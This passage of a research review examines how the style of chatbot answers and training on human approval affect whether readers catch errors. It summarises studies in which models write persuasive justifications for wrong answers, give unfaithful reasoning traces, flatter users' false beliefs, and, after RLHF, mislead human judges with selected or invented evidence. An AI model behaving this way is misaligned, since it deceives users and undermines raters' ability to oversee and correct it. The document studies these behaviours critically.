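| Confidence | Steyvers and colleagues, 81 people | Matched wording improved readers' judgments | Nearly |
| Confidence | Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people | Surer wording raised estimates | No |
| Length | Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people | Longer explanations raised estimates but not discrimination | No |
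| Fluency | Radboud University | Fluent and wrong rated as highly as curt and right | No |
| Friendliness | Liao and Sundar, 477 people | Conversational manner raised trust | False in both versions |
| Friendliness | Kellij and Kerstholt, 606 people | No reliable effect on trust | Similar, but one version was wordier |
| Explanation style | Sharma and colleagues, 99 people | No difference in ratings, clear differences in rankings | No |

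The evidence is strongest for confidence, because readers responded to it even when the models rewrote the same explanation. It is next strongest for length, whose effect on readers of chatbot answers is well established, but the evidence that length matters apart from the extra claims comes mostly from peer reviews and psychological explanations. The cleanest evidence for fluency is the small effect of readable colours on judgments of single statements. Friendliness may raise trust when it is strong enough for people to notice, though the results conflict. None of these experiments varied jargon, so the best guide is Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon makes explanations more satisfying under some conditions.

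Defenders of the information view could reply that "I am sure" is itself information about how far to rely on the answer, though not about carts or chemistry. A reader who becomes more doubtful after reading "I am not sure" does seem to be behaving sensibly. But the signal is useful only if the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong, and readers of the default explanations did little better than guessing.

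The results are good evidence that wording has some effect on belief even when the claims stay the same. They do not give a value for $E$, the effect of expert style in the salt example, because none of the experiments compared a full expert style with a plain version of the same mistake.

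## Do explanations and visible reasoning help readers catch errors?

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and some also display a reasoning trace. The extra text gives readers more to check, but it also makes the answer look more like an expert's. If readers weigh the reasons, as the information view holds, an explanation should help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because the case for a wrong answer is usually weaker. The style view holds that readers respond to the form, in which case an explanation should raise their acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

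The share of answers people judge correctly can't by itself show whether explanations help them catch errors or only make them accept more answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. They then judge 66% of its answers correctly. If explanations make them accept 90% of both, they judge 82% correctly, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The most useful experiments therefore include plenty of wrong answers and report separately how often people accept them.

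### What an explanation reveals about the model

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. An explanation written after the answer may happen to be faithful, but the way a model writes it does not ensure this. The model produces text that fits what came before, including the answer, so it can justify an answer it would not have chosen. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) describes models that did this for wrong answers, often by reframing the question or selecting details that supported the answer. Their explanations made wrong answers look right to people and to other models, though the human raters often disagreed with each other.

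A reasoning trace can influence the answer that follows it, because the model predicts the answer partly from the trace. But the trace is not a record of the calculations inside the model. Suppose a user asks a physics question and adds "I think it's B". The model might choose B because of that remark and still write a page of physics that never mentions it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that a model's reasoning trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that a trace can lead to a correct answer even if it means nothing to a reader. The paper adds that whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. Users of many chatbots may not see the traces at all, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead.

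An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader catch errors. A proof can be sound even if its author found the result some other way, and a reader who finds a flaw in a proof has good reason to doubt the result. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know why a model made a mistake or whether it will repeat it.

### Traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge answers they cannot work out themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. High-school graduates know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve these problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment.

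The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The acceptance rates below are the paper's, and $d'$ follows from them.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
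| Case for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw the two-sided explanation. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers, and they accepted fewer wrong ones. Only the one-sided case for the answer led people to accept more of both, and the increase was larger for right answers.

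These differences are all uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments. Even if every judgment is independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 14 percentage points. The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, which could easily be chance. The safest reading is that several kinds of explanation may have helped these readers a little, and that the two-sided one did the most to reduce acceptance of wrong answers.

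Two-sided explanations may help because people who can't solve a problem have trouble thinking of objections to a proposed solution, and these explanations supply some. Readers who saw them accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as people who saw no explanation, so the explanations did not simply make readers more suspicious. But the method works only if the model finds better objections to wrong answers than to right ones.

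Showing both sides may also be a poor choice for people who already know the subject. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with no explanation and 61.5% with both sides. Among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, it was 46.7% with no explanation and 56.7% with both sides. The first comparison probably involves few judgments, since the researchers had chosen people who would find the problems too hard.

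Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces, even though the one-sided explanations had played no part in producing R1's answers. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after R1 had answered.

This sense of understanding was much more strongly associated with accepting an answer than with the answer being correct. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. The paper's rates imply that 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap in acceptance, because participants judged each answer before rating its trace, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to call its trace helpful.

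### Sources and contradictions

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), gave 308 American adults eight general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional chatbot, and half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants saw both right and wrong answers with and without an explanation, and with and without three links to sources.

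The researchers produced the explanations by asking GPT-4o why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct. The explanations were therefore strictly post hoc, and some supported answers the model might never have given. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's, with $d'$ again worked out from the rates.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | $d'$ |
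|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

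Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was somewhat larger for right answers, but not reliably so. Participants were also more confident in their own answers when they had read an explanation. On these questions, they rated how well the response justified its answer almost the same whether the explanation supported a right answer (5.52 out of 7) or a wrong one (5.51). *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a study from before chatbots were common, also found that explanations increased reliance on an AI's recommendations even when the AI was wrong.

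Sources helped readers more than explanations did. Adding sources to answers without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The drop for wrong answers is the opposite of what the style view implies, since references are part of expert style. But these links could help in a way that invented references could not, because they led to real pages with mostly accurate information, which some people used.

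However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, but they were right more often than those who didn't open one (37.0% versus 24.2%). People who click may be more careful, so opening a source probably explains only part of the difference.

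Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one response, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of the continent's 430 million, or about half. Participants agreed with these self-contradictory responses 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong responses with consistent explanations. The researchers did not add the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

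Across the three responses, people still went along with the wrong answer about seven times in ten. This is more surprising than the drop, because the researchers expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions. People had the content they needed, as the information view requires, but most apparently did not use it, which the deference view explains more easily.

### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

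Whether an explanation helps also seems to depend on the problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students, two on visual puzzles and one on verbal logic. Participants in all three earned 10 Israeli shekels for each correct answer.

The visual puzzles were grids of shapes with a missing panel. In the first experiment, 27 students answered up to 16 puzzles three times each, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap marking the parts of the image that had most influenced a second, specialised model. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5. Seeing the explanation then raised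 confidence to 3.81 without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

In the second experiment, 100 other students each solved ten puzzles. The AI was right on six, so a student who accepted all its answers would have scored 60%. Students without the AI's help got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answers got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, whether they saw only the answer or also an explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities for each option.

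When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. This gap is not strong evidence that the explanations hid errors, because the differences between the groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055) and the two groups saw answers from different models, which made different mistakes. In an abstract on the same studies, Cohen, Feng and Bloch call the pattern a "Persuasion Paradox" and say that explanations "substantially suppress" recovery from errors, which is a stronger claim than the tests in the fuller paper support.

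The third experiment gave the opposite result. Eighty students each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with access to answers from ChatGPT-5 that were again correct 60% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
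| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations made students more likely both to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. Explanations that were merely persuasive could not do both. Students who saw the explanations were also the only group to score above 60%, the score from copying the AI every time, and their lead in accuracy over each of the other groups was clearly significant. The evidence on correcting errors is a little less clear, because the paper gives the same test statistic for error recovery as for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake in one of the two places.

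Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with logic and not with shapes because an LSAT question and its explanation are both made of words, so a reader can compare them directly. To check a paragraph about a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate it back into shapes and positions. But the visual explanations may also have been worse. The experiments used different models, and Claude sometimes struggled to count the shapes, so the researchers had to add the counts to some prompts.

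### Confidence from the mere presence of text

A stricter test of whether readers use an explanation's content is to give them an explanation of something else. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. A conventional forecasting program made the predictions, a standard method called SHAP calculated how much each input had contributed, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the result into prose. The same two language models, not people, read the explanations and judged the forecasts, so the study is at best suggestive about human readers.

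The judges estimated how far off each forecast was likely to be. They were right 45.0% of the time with no prose, 47.9% with the correct explanation and 45.8% with an explanation of a different week, and these differences were not significant. Their average confidence in the same three conditions was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5. The increase over no prose was significant for the correct explanation and just short of significant for the mismatched one (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. That is plausible, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the effects of the two explanations.

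In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the inputs by making past consumption unusually low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. The judges recognised 30.0% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no prose explanation, but only 15.0% when they saw one. The explanations were faithful, at least to the SHAP results, about how the forecasting program had used its inputs. They still made a bad forecast sound reasonable because they included no check of the input numbers.

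### When the model is usually right

Explanations can also raise accuracy. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict, from a network of who trusts whom, whether one user would trust another. Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions, with and without a model's explanation. The explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%.

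This is evidence that explanations can be useful, since most people would struggle to reason about such a network unaided. But the gain is an average across all questions, and a step-by-step explanation also reveals the model's answer. If the model was usually right, people could have improved by following it without checking anything, as in the example where accuracy rises from 66% to 82%. To show that the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, Wang and colleagues would need to compare results on the questions where the model was right with results on those where it was wrong.

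An experiment on medical diagnosis made that comparison. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For the harm to cancel the benefit overall, the loss on the remaining 27% of cases would have to be about 17 points:

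$$\frac{0.73 \times 6.3}{0.27} \approx 17$$

An explanation can help doctors make more correct diagnoses overall while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes are and how often the AI makes them outside the experiment.

### Sound steps with a wrong conclusion

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors that readers should have been able to catch from the text alone. They asked GPT-5 to analyse 15 critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. In seven of the responses, they left the reasoning intact but put an error in the conclusion. Twenty-four professionals then judged whether each response was correct.

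Friedman and colleagues sorted the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. When the conclusion was wrong, people judged medium-length responses correctly 54% of the time, compared with 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. When the conclusion was correct, they judged the response correctly between 71% and 81% of the time, depending on its length. The researchers suggest that medium-length responses give people enough to engage with without overwhelming them.

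This is weak evidence for an ideal length. Each question had a response of only one length, so the comparison rests on two or three wrong responses per group, and the contradictions in the medium ones may have been easier to notice. The 95% intervals are also wide (36% to 71% for medium responses and 17% to 49% for long ones). Still, the result fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raise readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

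Participants accepted most of the wrong conclusions in both short and long responses, even though the sentences before them supported the opposite answer. Some noticed the problem, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The usual advice to show more reasoning would not have helped, because the reasoning was already correct and readers needed to compare it with the conclusion.

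### Whether the reader can check the steps

These results make more sense if an explanation has two effects. It makes an answer more acceptable to anyone who sees nothing wrong with it, and it gives readers a chance to find a flaw. Suppose people accept a share $F_0$ of wrong answers without an explanation. With one, they find a flaw in a share $q$ of the wrong answers and reject those, and they accept a share $H$ of the rest. They then accept $(1-q)H$ of the wrong answers, which is an improvement only if

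$$q > 1 - \frac{F_0}{H}$$

If $F_0$ is 60% and $H$ is 75%, readers must find the flaw in more than one wrong answer in five to more than make up for the explanation's persuasive effect. For the reasoning traces in the exam-problem experiment, we can take $H$ to be 75.0%, the share of right answers that people accepted. The threshold is then about 28%. Readers seem to have found flaws at almost exactly that rate, so they accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation.

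$q$ depends mostly on whether readers can check the steps with the information they have. An LSAT passage contains everything needed to test an argument about it, and the model's explanations helped most on those questions. A paragraph about Brazil's population contains facts that few readers can confirm, so it persuades them unless the facts contradict each other or a link lets them look further. *ReTrace* (2025) tested ways of displaying reasoning traces, using questions whose answers were easy to verify. People who read the plain trace correctly judged 17 of 18 answers. The sample is tiny and no comparison group saw the answer alone, but the result is what one would expect if checking is easy.

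Some participants in the same study became more doubtful when they saw a model repeatedly check itself and hesitate. A reader can notice such signs of trouble in a raw trace without following the mathematics, but the tidier explanation a model writes afterwards may leave them out. This could explain why the full trace did at least as well as the two-sided explanation in the exam-problem experiment, although the differences there are too uncertain to show that there is anything to explain.

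None of these experiments varied how easy the steps were to check while keeping everything else the same. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that researchers usually measure how persuasive an explanation is instead of varying its persuasiveness to see how decisions change. A better test would pair one wrong answer with two explanations of equal length and polish. The mistaken step would conflict with something on the page in the first explanation and depend on an outside fact in the second. If checking is what matters, readers should reject the first much more often.

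Readers would also need a reason to look for errors. The LSAT students earned money for every correct answer, whereas the people who read that Brazil has two-thirds of South America's population received the same payment whatever they answered. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to payment alone. But the contradictions in Theta's explanations and in the critical-thinking responses were easy to check, and readers still often accepted the wrong answer.

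## Does training on human approval make answers more convincing than correct?

AI companies train models using ratings from people who probably miss many of the same errors as the readers in these experiments. If raters approve of a wrong answer because it is well written, training can make such answers more common.

### Three stages of training

Language models begin to learn expert style in the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text. The text includes textbooks, manuals and scientific papers, so a model must learn how specialists write to predict it well. It also learns how everyone else writes, and at this stage it will continue a forum argument as readily as a lecture.

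In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written demonstrations of good answers. The people who write these usually know the subject or have looked it up, so their orderly, confident style is justified. The model can pick up this style from fairly few examples without gaining the knowledge behind it. If a demonstration states a fact the model never learned, imitating it trains the model to guess.

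In the third stage, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which one they will choose. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies vary the details, and some use other models as raters alongside people.

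The gap in style between Llama 3's base and instruct versions points to the second and third stages but cannot separate them.

### Copying the style without the knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that imitation by itself can earn a model high ratings. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and early LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

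The table compares ChatGPT's answers with those of a LLaMA model before and after the LLaMA model trained on 150 million tokens (pieces of words) of imitation data. The last column compares ChatGPT with itself.

| Measure | Before | After | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
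| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation model's factual knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both models gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

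Part of the fall in the score may be an artefact, because the test requires an exact match with the expected answer and the new models had learned to give chatty answers. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind. But imitation can teach facts when the examples target them. Training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers raised the same model's score to 27.

The experiment explains how expert style spreads from one model to another but not where it began, because ChatGPT had already been through preference training. Imitation has since worked better for some skills. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models on worked solutions from its much larger R1 model and reported large gains in mathematics.

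### How a missed error earns a reward

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a method for turning paired comparisons into scores. Each answer has a score $r$, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other wins 88% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible.

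Suppose that a polished style is worth 0.8 points to raters and correctness is worth 2 points, but raters notice an error only 30% of the time. When they notice it, the plain right answer leads by 1.2 points. When they don't, the polished wrong answer leads by 0.8. The polished wrong answer therefore wins

$$0.3\,\sigma(-1.2) + 0.7\,\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.3 \times 0.23 + 0.7 \times 0.69 \approx 55\%$$

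of comparisons. These raters value correctness two and a half times as much as style, yet they choose the wrong answer slightly more often. To choose the right one at least half the time, they would have to notice about 41% of errors.

Training can turn a slight preference for polished wrong answers into a strong one. If raters choose a polished wrong answer over a correct one 55% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores the wrong answer about 0.2 points higher. A procedure that always keeps the highest-scoring answer will then pick the wrong one every time. Developers usually limit this by penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

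The same raters would still prefer a polished right answer to a polished wrong one in about 61% of comparisons. Training on approval therefore rewards accuracy when the model can produce a right answer. The risk is greatest on questions the model can't answer, where sounding more convincing is the easiest way to score higher.

### Assured answers hide errors from raters

The 30% in this example is invented, but *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives some idea of the real figure. The researchers collected 1,500 outputs from five models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some outputs sound cautious or authoritative, and made others use simple or technical words. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of outputs in which each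 group found factual errors, excluding refusals to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd workers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use short words and simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

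With no special instruction, crowd workers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. Some of their reports were probably mistaken, so they may have found an even smaller share of the real errors. Their instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

Crowd workers seem to have missed more errors when outputs sounded authoritative, while technical vocabulary made little difference. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction, so their error rates are also uncertain. Still, crowd workers reported fewer errors in the authoritative outputs even though the researchers found slightly more.

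Raters also had trouble judging facts separately from their general impression of an answer. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters reported more factual errors in it, even though its irrelevance didn't make its facts less accurate. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) similarly confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

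Assertive outputs also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this correlation does not show that assertiveness raised the ratings. The evidence that RLHF itself increases assertiveness is even weaker. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

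### Preference data and sycophancy

A reward model may not pick up raters' mistakes if it learns mostly from the cases they judged correctly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined both the preference data and a reward model. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or agreed more with the user, and then used these features to predict raters' choices. Their method has the same form as a Bradley–Terry model in which each answer's score is the sum of points for its features.

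Agreeing with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, or about 0.24 points of score. Style would therefore have to combine three or four features of that strength to add the 0.8 points in the invented example. If it added only 0.24 points, the plain right answer would win about 56% of the time. The advantage that approval gives a polished error depends on how many attractive features it combines, and expert style combines several.

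Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had trained Claude 2 with. For each misconception, they had a model write 4,096 replies that agreed with the user, and used another reward model to pick the most convincing one. The Claude 2 reward model scored this false reply higher than a true but unexplained correction 95% of the time. Adding an explanation of why the user was wrong usually made the correction score higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions, the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

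Crowd workers without internet access compared the explained corrections with the false replies. They tended to prefer the corrections, though less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. This is a severe test, since the false replies were the best of thousands of attempts, but strong optimisation against a reward model searches for exactly such replies.

Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while using it for reinforcement learning increased others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must contribute too.

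In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT after reports that it was too sycophantic. Later research suggests that human approval does not reward agreement in every case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data and found that raters preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but with many ties and differences between the datasets. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, and rewarding agreement with a true statement does not teach a model to flatter.

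### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this question most directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, comparing models before and after this kind of training. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its rewards came from either a reward model specific to this task or a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The other model wrote programs.

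The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge whether outputs were correct, and gave them a bonus for judging correctly. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it considerably changed how people judged the outputs.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
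|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in approval of wrong outputs (points) | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the rise.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of where the extra approval went. Approving a right output lowers the rate of wrong judgments, and approving a wrong output raises it. Write $\Delta A$ for the rise in approval and $\Delta E$ for the rise in wrong judgments. If the share of right outputs stayed constant, then as a share of all outputs,

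$$\text{extra approvals of wrong outputs} = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \text{extra approvals of right outputs} = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}$$

For programs, this gives about 14 points for wrong outputs and none for right ones. With the general reward, it gives 8.4 points for wrong outputs and 1.0 for right ones. With the task-specific reward, approval of wrong outputs rose by 10.8 points, while approval of right ones fell by 4.8.

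Nearly all of the increase went to wrong outputs, contrary to what the style view predicts, so readers became worse at telling right from wrong. This may be because training changed more than style. The question-answering model supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with subtle mistakes about causes. The other model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. These changes affect the information in an answer, or how easy it is to check, as much as its style.

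The three-minute time limit favoured the models, because few people could read a passage of about 5,000 tokens that quickly and readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and are now several generations old. Raters with more time or better tools would probably catch more errors, but current models answer harder questions, which makes their mistakes harder to find.

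Training that rewards approval can produce misleading answers because it reinforces whatever people approve. Wen and colleagues did not tell the models to deceive anyone, and their results don't require any intent to deceive. They also tested a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these unplanned errors.

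### Indifference to truth, and the cost of warmth

Stafford was using "bullshit" in the sense defined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished indifference to truth from lying. The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading "soft bullshit"* summarises an argument by Michael Hicks and colleagues at the University of Glasgow that language models produce "soft" bullshit, which involves no attempt to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims. They reject the usual word, "hallucination", because it implies that the model perceives things and sometimes misperceives them.

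Their argument is about what these systems are for, and would apply to a model that never went through RLHF. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement that can show what training adds. They compare a model's internal estimate that a statement is true with what it tells the user, and use $r$ for the correlation between the two:

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r|$$

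The index is near 1 when a model's claims have little to do with its estimates of what is true. It is near 0 for an honest model, but also for one that consistently claims the opposite of its estimates. Liang and colleagues found that RLHF raised the index. The result depends on how well researchers can measure a model's estimates, which is difficult to do, but it fits the finding that approval can rise without answers becoming more accurate.

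Style can affect accuracy even without preference training. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2025) fine-tuned five models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. The warm models had error rates roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Training models to sound colder did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone does not explain it. An authoritative style might not have the same effect as warmth, but developers cannot assume that changing a model's tone will leave its accuracy unchanged.

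### Separating style from quality

If raters reward style, a developer can try to estimate how much and subtract it. Chatbot Arena does this when it ranks models. Its "style control", introduced in 2024, adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $s$ describes an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists, and $\gamma$ is how much those features affect votes. Estimating $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together from the votes gives each model's strength as if the two answers had the same style.

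Suppose model B is stronger than model A by 0.1 points, but A's longer answers add 0.3 points to its score. A wins about 55% of the votes and ranks above B. With style control, A would win an estimated 48% of comparisons between equally long answers, so B ranks higher. When Chatbot Arena first applied the method, length mattered more than formatting, and some small models with long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking. The site made style control its default in 2025.

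The method measures only features that a program can count easily, so it does not remove the effect of a confident tone or an invented explanation. It may also remove too much, because longer answers often contain useful information. The correction changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains a model on the original votes will still reward style unless the reward model includes a similar correction.

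### Models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to compare answers. This would help if the models detected errors that people miss, but a model trained on human text and human approval may well share some human weaknesses. When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 judge their imitation models, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', although it preferred ChatGPT slightly more than they did.

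In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model argue for an answer that differed from another model's, and counted how often the second model adopted it. They varied what came with the argument, for example a reasoning trace or meaningless text of the same length.

| Added to the argument | Second model persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The first model's reasoning trace | 65.8% |
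| Padding with no meaning | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding produced about 80% of the gain from real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked better than either. Content still mattered, because reasoning borrowed from another model made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning. People would presumably find random tokens suspicious, so models have some weaknesses of their own in addition to those they share with people. However, the models in this experiment were defending their own answers, which is not quite the same as judging between two other answers.

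Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models accepted a counterargument more often when a user gave it as a reply than when the models compared it side by side with the original answer. Detailed reasoning in a user's reply made models more likely to give way, even when its conclusion was wrong. But casual objections with little justification swayed them more than formal critiques did, so sounding like an expert is not always the most effective way to persuade a model.

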